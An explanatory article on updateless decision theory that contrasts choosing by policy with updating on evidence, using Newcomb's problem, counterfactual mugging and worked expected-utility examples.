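# Updateless decision theory: choosing by policy or by first-person expectation

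## Beliefs, evidence and the two standard theories of choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. In most versions, the agent picks the act that looks best given its evidence. In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai set out in 2009 on the online forum LessWrong, the agent instead compares complete rules for responding to evidence, using the beliefs it held before the evidence came in. It then does what the best rule prescribes for the evidence it has. The two procedures lead to the same act in most everyday situations, but philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about which to trust when they lead to different acts. The disagreement involves some concepts from probability theory and two older theories of choice.

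### Worlds, probabilities and utilities

A possible world is a way things might be, specified in every detail the agent could care about. An agent that does not know which world is actual assigns each possible world a probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. The agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to these worlds before it receives a particular piece of evidence. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome or a whole world. In the examples that follow, one dollar counts as one unit of utility, which is unrealistic for large sums but keeps the arithmetic simple.

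Updating means replacing the prior by probabilities conditional on what one has observed. The probability of a hypothesis H conditional on evidence E, by the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, is

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E),

provided that P(E) is not zero. Bayes' rule is the same formula with the numerator written out as P(E | H) × P(H).

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of your sight. If it lands heads, she fills a bag with three red marbles and one blue; if it lands tails, with one red and three blue. You draw a marble and it is red. Before the draw there were four kinds of world. Heads-and-red had probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, heads-and-blue 1/8, tails-and-red 1/8, and tails-and-blue 3/8. The red marble rules out both kinds of blue world. The remaining 3/8 and 1/8 add up to 1/2, so dividing each by 1/2 gives a probability of 3/4 for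 heads and 1/4 for tails. Updating therefore sets the probabilities of worlds that conflict with the evidence to zero and scales up the others in proportion. The zeros matter for what follows because an agent who has updated gives no weight to how things would have gone in a blue world.

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose that after the draw you can buy a $6 ticket that pays $10 if the coin landed heads. Under the prior, the ticket is worth $5, so buying it loses $1 on average. After a red marble, it is worth $7.50 and buying it gains $1.50; after a blue one, it is worth $2.50 and buying it loses $3.50.

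### Two meanings of "if I do this"

The coin had landed before you decided about the ticket, and buying the ticket told you nothing about it, so the same weights applied whether or not you bought it. Often the weights have to vary with the act. The lecture notes *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describe a student who reasons that studying is a waste of effort whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, so she had better not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as equally likely either way. Suppose passing is worth 5 to her if she hasn't studied and 1 if she has, and failing is worth −2 if she hasn't studied and −8 if she has. If studying raises her chance of passing from 20% to 90%, its expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, while that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

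The expected utility of an act A is the sum, over the possible states S of the world, of P(S if A) × U(S and A). The "if" means something different in each of the two standard theories.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability of a state given an act, P(S | A). The agent asks how likely each state is supposing it performs the act, and counts the act itself as evidence. Causal decision theory (CDT) considers only how the act affects the state. The difference is easy to miss because causes usually produce correlations, but correlations also arise in other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, though the first toss has no effect on the second.

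CDT has several formal versions. David Lewis's 1981 version uses what he called dependency hypotheses. Each is a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now. The expected utility of an act A is the sum of P(K) × U(K and A) over all dependency hypotheses K. The probabilities P(K) are the same for every act, since the agent cannot influence which hypothesis is true.

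### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case in which the theories disagree, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a reliable predictor forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this and wants only money.

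| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A follower of CDT takes both boxes. The predictor has already acted, so nothing the agent does now can move money into or out of the opaque box. Let p be the agent's probability that the million is there. One-boxing has an expected utility of 1,000,000p and two-boxing has 1,000,000p + 1,000, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever p is. Two-boxing also dominates one-boxing, meaning it does better in every column of the table.

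A follower of EDT takes one box. Suppose the agent is 95% confident that the million is there if it one-boxes, and 5% confident if it two-boxes. One-boxing then has an expected value of 0.95 × 1,000,000 = $950,000, and two-boxing has an expected value of 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = $51,000. (*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the same calculation in pounds.) With these prizes, and a predictor equally good at spotting either choice, one-boxing has the higher expected value at any accuracy above 50.05%.

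The obvious argument for one-boxing is that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while those who take both nearly always leave with a thousand, and the only aim was to get rich. Defenders of CDT reply that the people who left with a thousand could never have got a million. The *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* notes compare them to people who must press the button that matches their hair colour, where "blonde" pays a million and "dark" a thousand. Blondes do better, but a dark-haired person could not have won by pressing the other button. Much of the dispute is over whether this analogy holds, because the agent is still making the choice, whereas hair colour is already settled.

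Another argument for taking both boxes appeals to good advice. A friend who wished you well and could see into the opaque box would tell you to take both, whether that box was empty or full. You know this without asking her, and it seems perverse to act against the advice of someone who shares your aims and has all the facts.

EDT has trouble with other cases too. Suppose, as tobacco companies once suggested, that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a single gene causes both cancer and the wish to smoke. Suppose also that smoking has a utility of 1 and cancer a utility of −10, and that the probability of cancer is 80% if one smokes and 20% if one does not. Smoking then has an evidential expected utility of −7 and abstaining one of −2, so a follower of EDT gives up a harmless pleasure only to avoid bad news about a gene that he already has or lacks. Defenders of EDT reply that a real smoker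 would notice the craving first, and once he has taken it into account as evidence for the gene, smoking gives him no further evidence. That reply may resolve the medical cases, but it does not obviously carry over to Newcomb's problem, where the predictor tracks the choice itself.

Philosophers have argued over the two boxes for more than fifty years without agreeing. Two side results of the argument matter more here than the verdict, and the first concerns CDT. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a conciliatory position on which a rational person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box, because the disposition will prompt a favourable forecast, even though one-boxing itself is still irrational when the moment comes.

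The other concerns EDT. Suppose the agent can look into the opaque box before choosing. Whatever it sees there, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, so a follower of EDT will take both. Before looking, the same agent regards the prospect of taking both as terrible news, because people who are going to do so mostly face an empty opaque box. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* includes an exercise in showing that such an agent would pay £500 not to see what is in the box. So followers of either theory can dread or regret at one time what they judge best at another.

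### What a person expects to see

In everyday life, people usually think about what will happen to them and rarely about probabilities over worlds. Subjective anticipation is what a person expects to experience next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, wrote in his 2009 essay *The Anthropic Trilemma* that he could not let go of the question "What will I see happen next?"

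Anticipation ordinarily both predicts experience and guides choice. Someone who anticipates a sharp pain at the dentist's is right or wrong depending on whether the pain comes. She may also ask for an anaesthetic because the pain will be hers. In a draft on prediction and decision, the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi (2026) draws a related distinction. A player may predict that she will lose a match or decide to throw it, and Hieronymi observes that in some sense she ends up with the same view of her future either way. But her opponent's form bears on the prediction, while a bribe would bear on the decision.

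In ordinary life, people can base their choices on what they expect to experience because each person has exactly one future self. Yudkowsky's essay shows that this connection becomes less clear when a person can have several. If a person, or a conscious computer program, splits into two copies, and one will see red and the other green, it seems natural to anticipate each colour with a probability of 50%. The essay leaves open whether three copies that see green should count for three times as much as one that sees red. Yudkowsky was still unwilling to separate anticipation from self-interest. He did not believe that, if he were really selfish, he could jump off a cliff without worrying because somebody else would hit the ground.

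The 2011 post *Subjective anticipation as a decision process* instead keeps only anticipation's role in guiding choice. It replaces the question of whether a person feels connected to some future self with the question of how many chocolate bars that self would have to get before the person would give up one now. The answer is an exchange rate between utilities and involves no prediction. One difficulty, acknowledged in the post, is that a person might give up chocolate for a copy out of generosity.

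Wei Dai suggested a harsher test, a copy-and-torture scenario that LessWrong contributors took up in *Are you convinced yet there is something wrong with this whole business*. A machine is about to copy you once, and the two copies will be labelled A and B at random. A will get a button and will be tortured if it presses it. If A doesn't press, B will be tortured for longer. Before the copying, you would want A to press, because you have no reason to favour either label and pressing means less torture in all. Afterwards, A knows that it is A and correctly anticipates torture if and only if it presses. If that prediction guides its choice, it will not press. Dai concluded that an ideally rational A would press anyway, and that its anticipation would then play no part in the decision. A more cautious reader could accept only that you would have had good reason to commit A to pressing before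 the copying, if you had been able to.

### Judging from beforehand and judging from here

Dai's case depends on two ways of evaluating the same act. Evaluating it ex ante means judging it from before the observations, using the prior. Evaluating it in the first person, or "de se" (Lewis's term for beliefs about oneself), means using one's present evidence and considering one's own prospects.

First-person evaluation involves beliefs about who one is as well as facts about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) retells John Perry's story of following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He already believed that the shopper was making a mess, but his new belief about which person he was made him stop and rearrange his cart. Lewis gave a more extreme example, in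 which two gods know every fact about their world but neither knows which of the two he is. Even a detailed probability distribution over worlds does not represent the knowledge each god is missing.

For the marbles, ex ante and first-person evaluation agree. There are four possible rules for buying the ticket. Ex ante, buying only after a red marble gains $0.75 on average, never buying gains nothing, always buying loses $1, and buying only after a blue marble loses $1.75. The best rule has you buy when you see red, as you would if you updated on the red marble and then maximised your expected gain.

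In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe the ex ante perspective as the question of what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, time. They take one-boxing to be the best policy in this sense for Newcomb's problem, but note that the answer can depend on which earlier time is used. If the predictor worked from the agent's DNA at birth, a follower of CDT who considered the matter at any time after being born would still want to two-box, because the predictor would already have made the forecast. They therefore adopt an evidential notion of the best policy, on which the agent's policy counts as evidence about the forecast.

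The conflict can also arise without a predictor or a copying machine. The economists Piccione and Rubinstein studied decision makers who forget things. Battigalli (1997) reports their point that a plan that is best ex ante can be time inconsistent, meaning that the decision maker may want to depart from it partway through even though her preferences over outcomes have not changed. In the older literature on inconsistent planning, which goes back to Robert Strotz in 1956, the inconsistency came from a change in preferences.

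Should an agent act on what it now expects, or on the rule it would have chosen beforehand? If it should follow the rule, could an agent with suitable beliefs about who and where it is make the same choice simply by acting on its present expectations? Cooper and colleagues ask this second question about CDT in particular.

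## How updateless decision theory chooses

Updateless decision theory (UDT) compares policies, which are rules that assign an action to every observation the agent might make. Wei Dai arrived at it by asking how a computer program should choose. His first version compared single outputs instead of policies, and about six months later he found a simple problem on which it fails.

### The agent as a program

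In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, a program S. S receives an input X, a string of bits containing all of the AI's memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y, the decision. Dai wanted to know what S should be, so "run S" does not answer the question of what to return.

Dai first considered how an output of S affects other programs. Suppose a program calls S as a subroutine, passing S an input and using what S returns. If S returns Y on input X, then every program that calls S with X gets Y, and someone who knows the calling program can trace what happens in the rest of its run. Dai called these effects the computational consequences of Y.

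A program may instead contain a different subroutine, S′, that always gives the same outputs as S. Then the choice of Y makes a difference there too. The link can also be partial. For example, S′ might return only the first bit of what S returns, or agree with S on only some inputs. In all these cases, the output of one computation mathematically limits what the output of another can be. This is called logical dependence, and it doesn't require a signal to pass between the two. For example, calculators in Lima and Oslo both show 391 for 17 × 23, though neither affects the other.

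Dai modeled the physical universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. For example, suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem forecasts by running an exact copy of S. The program for that world then calls S twice with the same input, once when the predictor decides whether to fill the opaque box and once when the agent chooses. Both calls return the same output, so the agent gets $1,000,000 if that output is "take one box" and $1,000 if it is "take both".

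The agent's preferences concern the execution histories of such programs, where an execution history is the full record of one run. S contains a list of world programs P₁, P₂, P₃, ... and a utility function that assigns a number to each combination of histories, one history per program. The list has more than one entry because the agent may not know which program its universe is. If what the agent wants in one world doesn't depend on what happens in another, a probability for each program and a utility for each of its histories are enough to describe its preferences. The general form also covers an agent that wants a certain theorem to be proved in at least one world and doesn't care which. Dai thought the list should by default include every mathematical structure, since nobody can rule out that all of them exist physically.

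S usually cannot work out everything that follows from an output, for instance because the predictor's code may be too long to trace. Dai therefore assumed that S has a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that assigns probabilities to the possible histories if S returns Y on input X. S uses these probabilities to calculate the expected utility of each possible output and returns the output with the highest. Dai acknowledged that he did not know how the subroutine should work, which raises the problem of how a prior can include uncertainty about logic, or how to translate human preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. He even called the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty a temporary placeholder.

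### What happens to the observation

S never revises its probabilities during this procedure. Some world programs may neither call S with input X nor otherwise depend on what S returns for X. Their histories are the same whichever output S chooses, so they add the same amount to every expected utility and S can leave them out of the comparison. Dai noted that S therefore doesn't need to set their probabilities to zero and scale up the others, as an agent that updates would.

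The bag of marbles shows why choosing by policy and updating first often lead to the same choice. Under the prior, buying the $6 ticket on heads after a red marble adds 3/8 × $4 − 1/8 × $6 = $0.75 to the value of your policy. If you update first, the gain is $1.50. The gain doubles because updating divides it by 1/2, the prior probability of drawing red. Dividing every option's gain by the same positive number doesn't change which option is best.

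Dai's own example was an urn with five red and five white balls. An AI predicts the colour of each ball before it is drawn. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears, so confident mistakes lower its score the most. Its policy maps the colours seen so far to a prediction for the next ball.

The balls can come out in 252 equally likely colour orders. The first ball is red in 126 of them, and the second is also red in 56 of those. The policy's entry for "one ball so far, and it was red" affects the score only in the 126 orders that start with red. If the entry is p, it scores log p in 56 of these orders and log(1 − p) in the other 70. The best value of p is 56/126, or 4/9. An agent that updated would give the same answer, since four of the nine remaining balls are red. In a sample run that Dai printed, the predictions start at 0.5 and fall to 0.444 after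 a red ball.

In both examples, each entry in the policy affects only the worlds where the agent makes the corresponding observation. This isn't true in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor rewards the agent after one result of a coin toss for what the agent would have done after the other.

### Two copies with different numbers

Dai published his correction in February 2010. He now called the original theory UDT1 and the new one UDT1.1, and he used this problem to show the difference. An experimenter has just copied you and given one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy learns its own number and must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option.

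A UDT1 agent with the number 1 has to work out how copy 2's choice depends on its own. It might conclude that copy 2 will make the same choice, since both run the same program, in which case neither option earns anything. Or it might conclude that copy 2 will choose the opposite option. Then A and B both earn the money, so copy 1 has no reason to prefer either and might as well pick A. But copy 2 runs the same program, so it reasons the same way and also picks A, and they get nothing.

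A UDT1.1 agent first ignores its own number and considers the four possible policies for responding to both numbers, two of which earn the money. It chooses one of those two, say "A on 1, B on 2", and then does what that policy assigns to its own number. The other copy chooses the same policy because it has the same program and preferences and breaks ties in the same way. In *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, a later post that collects his mailing-list messages, Dai explained that UDT1 optimises over possible outputs for the input it has received, while UDT1.1 optimises over possible mappings from inputs to outputs.

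### The formula

Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out both versions exactly. For UDT1.1, the expected utility of a policy f is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over every E that the agent considers possible. The symbols have these meanings:

- f is a policy, a function that assigns an output to every input the agent might receive. McAllister calls the set of available policies I.
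- E is a sequence ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩ with one execution history for each world program on the agent's list.
- U(E) is the utility of things going that way in all of those worlds.
- M(f, E) is the mathematical intuition. It is the probability that the world programs would have exactly the histories in E if the agent's algorithm implemented f. For any one policy, these probabilities add up to 1.

The agent finds the policy f\* with the highest EU. When it receives an input X, it outputs f\*(X).

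The numbered-copies case has a single world program, so each E is a single history, and the histories differ only in what each copy chooses. Let U be the total dollars the two copies receive. Each policy determines both choices, so M assigns probability 1 to one history and 0 to the rest.

| Policy | Output on 1 | Output on 2 | History with M = 1 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | A | A | Both choose A | 0 |
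| f₂ | B | B | Both choose B | 0 |
| f₃ | A | B | Copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B | 20 |
| f₄ | B | A | Copy 1 chooses B, copy 2 chooses A | 20 |

The policies f₃ and f₄ tie. If the agent takes the first on the list, f\* is f₃, and the copies output f₃(1) = A and f₃(2) = B.

In McAllister's formula for UDT1, M depends on the input received and one output for it, rather than on a whole policy, so it has to supply a probability, q, that the other copy chooses differently. If M treats the labels A and B alike, each option has an expected utility of 20q. The options tie whatever q is, and two copies that break the tie in the same way get nothing. A builder could make UDT1 work by giving it an M on which copy 1 always chooses A and copy 2 always chooses B. Copy 1 would then prefer A and copy 2 would prefer B. But the opposite M would work equally well, so the builder would have to solve the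 problem first and write the solution into M.

X does not appear in the formula for EU(f). The agent uses its observation only to select an entry in the policy it has already ranked best, and its choice doesn't depend on any updated belief. McAllister remarks that an agent that remembers f\* never has to calculate an expected utility again. A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes a similar program, which reads the entry for X from a giant lookup table written by a creator with unlimited time.

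The prior enters the choice through M or U. M can include the agent's uncertainty about how the worlds will run. In Dai's original version, the weights on different world programs are part of the agent's preferences, and so are included in U. Both methods give the same totals.

The formula allows the agent to update for other purposes. For example, a copy that sees the number 1 knows that it is copy 1. Benja Fallenstein, who worked on a simpler form of the theory, thought that updating was the right way to find out what the world is probably like, but that it was a mistake to use the results in an expected utility calculation.

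### A finite version

Fallenstein set out that simpler form in 2014, in *SUDT*, which stands for Simple Updateless Decision Theory. It has no programs and no mathematical intuition. The modeller lists the situations in which the agent might have to act, the actions available in each, the possible worlds with their probabilities, and the outcomes with their utilities. An outcome rule then says what happens in each world under each policy. The agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

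Σ P(w) × U(outcome of policy f in world w),

summed over the worlds w. Fallenstein called this a toy theory, meant for problems that people already solved informally in this way. One commenter asked how it would handle a coin that someone tosses only if the agent acts in a certain way, and suggested a one-player game tree as an alternative model.

Newcomb's problem has only one situation, so a policy is just "take one box" or "take both". If the worlds are "the predictor is right", with a probability of 0.95, and "the predictor is wrong", with 0.05, the formula gives the same values as EDT, $950,000 for one-boxing and $51,000 for two-boxing.

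A different modeller might let the worlds be "the opaque box is full" and "the opaque box is empty", with fixed probabilities. The same formula then favours two-boxing, as CDT does. So ranking policies by the prior does not settle Newcomb's problem on its own. The answer also depends on whether the forecast varies with the policy. In SUDT, the modeller decides this when writing down the worlds and the outcome rule. In McAllister's formula, it depends on how we read the phrase "if the agent's algorithm implemented f" in the definition of M, and that "if" is open to the same dispute that divides EDT and CDT.

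### Two ideas that can come apart

UDT combines the idea of choosing a policy with the idea that an agent's choice is the output of a computation that may occur in several places. Dai presented the two ideas together, but neither requires the other.

The 2010 post *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* keeps only the choice of policy from UDT, which is to choose the strategy with the highest expected utility. Its author thought this simple lesson might get lost among the remarks about AI and was easy to separate from the rest. In a one-player game, the player's strategy fixes the probability of every way the game can go, and each way ends with a utility. Someone can accept this lesson and still believe that a strategy matters only through what it causes. Such a person would plan the marble purchases as UDT prescribes but take both of Newcomb's boxes, like the modeller with the fixed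 probabilities.

A decision theory can also keep only the idea about computation. Suppose two runs of the same program are in identical rooms with identical inputs, and each can either keep $1 or send $3 to the other. A follower of CDT keeps the dollar, since its choice has no effect on what the other run sends. An agent that regards its choice as the output of a shared computation sends the $3, because it expects both runs to do the same thing and $3 each is better than $1 each. Choosing a policy here is the same as choosing an action, because there is only one input to plan for. The agent could still update on everything it has seen, and then ask which of the remaining worlds contain the same computation.

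Timeless decision theory (TDT) has this second form. Dai wrote his 2009 post because Yudkowsky had not yet published the theory, and six days later Yudkowsky summarised it in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Under TDT, an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it carries out. In Newcomb's problem the forecast depends on that output, so a TDT agent takes one box. But the agent chooses an act given its current knowledge, so once an observation has ruled out a world, it no longer counts what its choice would have meant there.

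Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky later developed with Nate Soares, is closer to UDT. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses it in *On Functional Decision Theory*, using a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. If the agent sees $1 million in one box, Schwarz thinks it should take both, which guarantees it an extra $1,000, even though people who take one box usually end up richer. An agent that follows FDT instead supposes that its decision function gave some other output for this input, and works out what would then have happened, including what the predictor would have forecast. In doing so, it disregards the million it can see. FDT is therefore like UDT in not updating on what the agent observes, as well as in its idea about computation.

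| Theory | What the agent compares | Updates first? | Do other runs of the same computation depend on the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Acts | Yes | Only if the act causes a change in them |
| EDT | Acts | Yes | Only so far as the act is evidence about them |
| TDT | Acts | Yes | Yes |
| FDT | Outputs for the present input; policies in some versions | No | Yes |
| UDT1 | Outputs for the present input | No | Yes |
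| UDT1.1 | Policies | No | Yes |

FDT and UDT also represent dependence differently. For FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares draw a causal graph with a node for the decision function and ask what follows from changing that node. For UDT, Dai left that question to the mathematical intuition.

Schwarz objects that FDT leaves the probabilities under its central supposition unspecified, and his objection applies equally to M. If S is a deterministic program, it returns one particular output on X. Saying that it returns anything else is false in the way that 17 × 23 = 392 is false, and it is hard to say what would be the case if it were true. An agent that hasn't finished deliberating doesn't yet know its output, so it can give every possible output some probability and reason from there. But this reasoning can go wrong. Suppose the agent knows that it always picks the best option and that option B is worth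 $7. It might infer that if it picked A, A would have to be worth at least $7, even if A is actually worth less. Exact copies raise less difficulty than rough predictors, because two runs of one program on the same input clearly agree. UDT has no general rule for which other computations count as dependent on the agent's own, so what it recommends when the predictor is a human with a good track record depends on what M happens to contain.

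Dai found another difficulty, which remains even when the dependence is clear. In one variant of Newcomb's problem in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, the predictor simulates the agent for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and predicts one-boxing only if the simulation has returned "one box" by then. The agent has 10²⁰⁰ steps. If it takes more than 10¹⁰⁰ steps to decide, the opaque box is empty even if it takes only that box. Two programs can therefore implement the same policy and earn different amounts, a difference that EU(f) can't capture because it depends only on the policy.

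Dai's proposed remedy, UDT2, has the agent choose which program to turn itself into and how long to deliberate first. It would also handle the numbered copies if each copy expects the other to turn into the same program: "return A if the input is 1, otherwise return B". Dai never made UDT2 precise, and he was not very happy with the idea when he reposted it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) also studies agents that can modify themselves. Its formalism does not explicitly represent time or causation, so the modeller has to assume, when setting up each decision problem, that a change to the agent affects only its future.

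## When choosing a policy and updating on evidence give different answers

In the bag-of-marbles problem, an agent that updates buys the same tickets as an agent that follows UDT. A short derivation shows which features of the problem make them agree. Any of these features can be absent, and most of the well-known cases in which UDT gives surprising advice lack one of them.

### The condition for agreement

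Let x be an observation, meaning everything the agent has seen by the time it acts, and let f(x) be the action that policy f assigns to x. Suppose that each world w shows the agent exactly one observation, and that the policy has no influence on P(w) or on P(x | w), the probability of seeing x in that world. Suppose also that the payoff depends only on the world and on the action taken there. The ex ante value of f is then the sum, over all pairs of a world and an observation, of

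P(w) × P(x | w) × U(w, f(x)).

By the definition of conditional probability, P(w) × P(x | w) equals P(x) × P(w | x). The terms for any one observation therefore add up to

P(x) × Σ P(w | x) × U(w, f(x)),

where the sum now runs over worlds only. The part after P(x) is the expected utility of the action f(x) for an agent that has updated on x. No other observation's terms contain f(x), so the agent can choose the best action for each observation separately. P(x) is the same whichever action it chooses, so it has no effect on which one is best. Choosing the best policy and updating therefore lead to the same action for every observation that has a positive probability. If an observation has probability zero, the policy can assign anything to it at no cost, and updating on it is undefined.

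For example, suppose the chance of rain is 30%, and the forecaster predicts rain on 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. Carrying an umbrella costs 2 units of utility in any weather, and getting caught in the rain without one costs 10. Each forecast then contributes the following to the value of a policy:

| | Carry the umbrella | Leave it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of rain | −0.76 | −2.40 |
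| Forecast of dry weather | −1.24 | −0.60 |

The best policy takes the better number from each row, so you carry the umbrella only after a forecast of rain, and your average loss is 1.36. If you update instead, a forecast of rain raises the probability of rain to 63%. Your average loss is then 6.3 if you leave the umbrella at home and 2 if you carry it. These are the numbers in the top row divided by 0.38, the probability of that forecast.

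Economists call this kind of agreement dynamic consistency. Siniscalchi (2011) explains that an agent that updates by Bayes' rule and keeps the same attitude to risk will, at a later decision point, still favor the course of action it judged best beforehand. In *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, Ghirardato (2002) formally proved how dynamic consistency, expected utility and Bayesian updating are related. An ordinary decision tree has the features needed for agreement, provided the agent forgets nothing. A choice at one point in the tree can affect only the branches that follow from it.

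Without those features, the contribution of an observation x is

P(x, if the policy is f) × (expected utility after x, if the policy is f),

and either factor may depend on the whole policy. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, an entry in an online collection of explanatory articles, describes the difference in terms of what a payoff may depend on. Updating works when the payoff depends only on how the agent responds to the input it actually received, while an updateless agent can also handle payoffs that depend on how it would respond to other inputs.

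When the two methods give different answers, an agent that chooses by policy has at least as high an expected value under the prior as one that updates. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) points out that an agent choosing by policy can choose to act as if it had updated. An agent that updates can't always imitate the best policy. This settles which method has the higher expected value under the prior, but not whether an agent should still care about that value after it has seen the evidence.

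### Counterfactual mugging

The payoff in one world can depend on what the agent would have done in another. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagined Omega, a being that can predict your decisions and that you know to be honest. Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails. You knew nothing about the deal before the toss.

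There is only one choice to make, which is what to do after tails. Each policy's ex ante value has a part from heads and a part from tails:

| Policy after tails | From heads | From tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $5,000 | −$50 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A UDT agent pays because the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 and the policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. An agent that updates on tails sets the probability of heads to zero, which removes the $5,000 that heads contributes to the expected value of paying. Paying then loses $100 and refusing loses nothing, so this agent refuses. The agent sees tails half the time under either policy. The two methods differ only because the payoff after heads depends on what the agent would do after tails.

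Nesov ruled out other motives for paying. You will never meet Omega again, so you can't be building a reputation. He also asked readers to assume that the coin is deterministic, so that even if quantum physics produces many branching worlds, the coin lands tails in nearly all of them. This means you can't be paying to benefit a version of yourself in another branch.

The result doesn't require a perfect predictor. If Omega is right with probability r both about people who would pay and about people who would refuse, paying is worth 5,000r − 50 dollars and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − r) dollars. Paying has the higher ex ante value whenever r is above 50.5%.

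Followers of CDT and EDT both refuse to pay, as LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging* records. Paying can't cause the coin to have landed differently, and once the agent knows the coin landed tails, its decision to pay is evidence only that it will be $100 poorer. But LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that both agents would have agreed to pay if asked early enough. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent and running a simulation. A follower of CDT will commit to paying before the scan, since the commitment would affect what the scan picks up. After the scan it will refuse, even if it doesn't yet know how the coin landed. A follower of EDT will commit at any time until it learns the result, as long as it takes its own decision as evidence about the simulation's. Both descriptions assume that the agent is sure it isn't itself the simulation. An agent that doubts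 this may decide to pay after all, a possibility covered in the later discussion of beliefs about where one is.

Whether UDT recommends paying depends on the prior. A comment under Nesov's post introduced "No-mega", who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the prior probability of meeting No-mega is p and that of meeting Omega is 1 − p. With Nesov's amounts, a policy of paying Omega has an expected value of $4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $10,000p, so a UDT agent refuses if p is above about 33%. It refuses even after it meets Omega, because it doesn't use that observation to remove No-mega from the calculation.

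*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game with the same structure, in which the predictor is another player. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob's probability that it is high drops to zero and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will be certain that any card she hides is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high one. That policy costs her an average of 50 cents a game. If she never shows a card, Bob's probability stays at one half and she loses 25 cents every game. Alice therefore shows the low card if she updates on having drawn it, but if she follows UDT, she hides it and accepts the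 25-cent loss so that Bob can't infer that her card is high whenever she hides it.

### When the policy affects what the agent sees

Newcomb's problem becomes a test of updating when both boxes are transparent. *Functional Decision Theory*, by Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), credits this variant to Gary Drescher. One box holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the other if and only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the million. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses the original problem to compare treating acts as causes with treating them as evidence, and the transparent version to examine how observations should change an agent's beliefs.

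Suppose the forecast is right 99% of the time and the agent sees the million. A follower of CDT takes both boxes, as it does when one box is opaque. A follower of EDT also takes both boxes, because it can already see the million, so its choice gives it no further evidence about whether the money is there.

A policy has to cover both possible observations, which gives four policies:

| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Probability that it is full | Ex ante value |
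|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | 99% | $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | 99% | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 1% | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | 1% | $10,010 |

A UDT agent chooses the policy in the top row, leaving the $1,000 if it sees a full box and taking both boxes if it sees an empty one. The predictor forecasts only what the agent would do on seeing a full box, so the agent gains nothing by leaving the $1,000 when the box is empty.

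For a full box, one-boxing contributes $990,000 to the ex ante value and two-boxing contributes $10,010. An agent that updates divides each contribution by the probability of seeing a full box, and this is the step in the derivation where updating and choosing by policy can give different answers. In the umbrella example, the ranking stayed the same because the agent divided both options by the same number. Here it divides one-boxing's contribution by 0.99 and two-boxing's by 0.01, which gives $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and reverses the ranking.

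If the predictor were perfect, anyone who would take both boxes on seeing the million would never see it, so "take both" would be a plan for a situation that never arises. An agent certain that it had this policy would assign zero probability to seeing the million, so it couldn't condition on seeing it. A predictor that is right 99% of the time avoids this problem because two-boxers sometimes do see the million.

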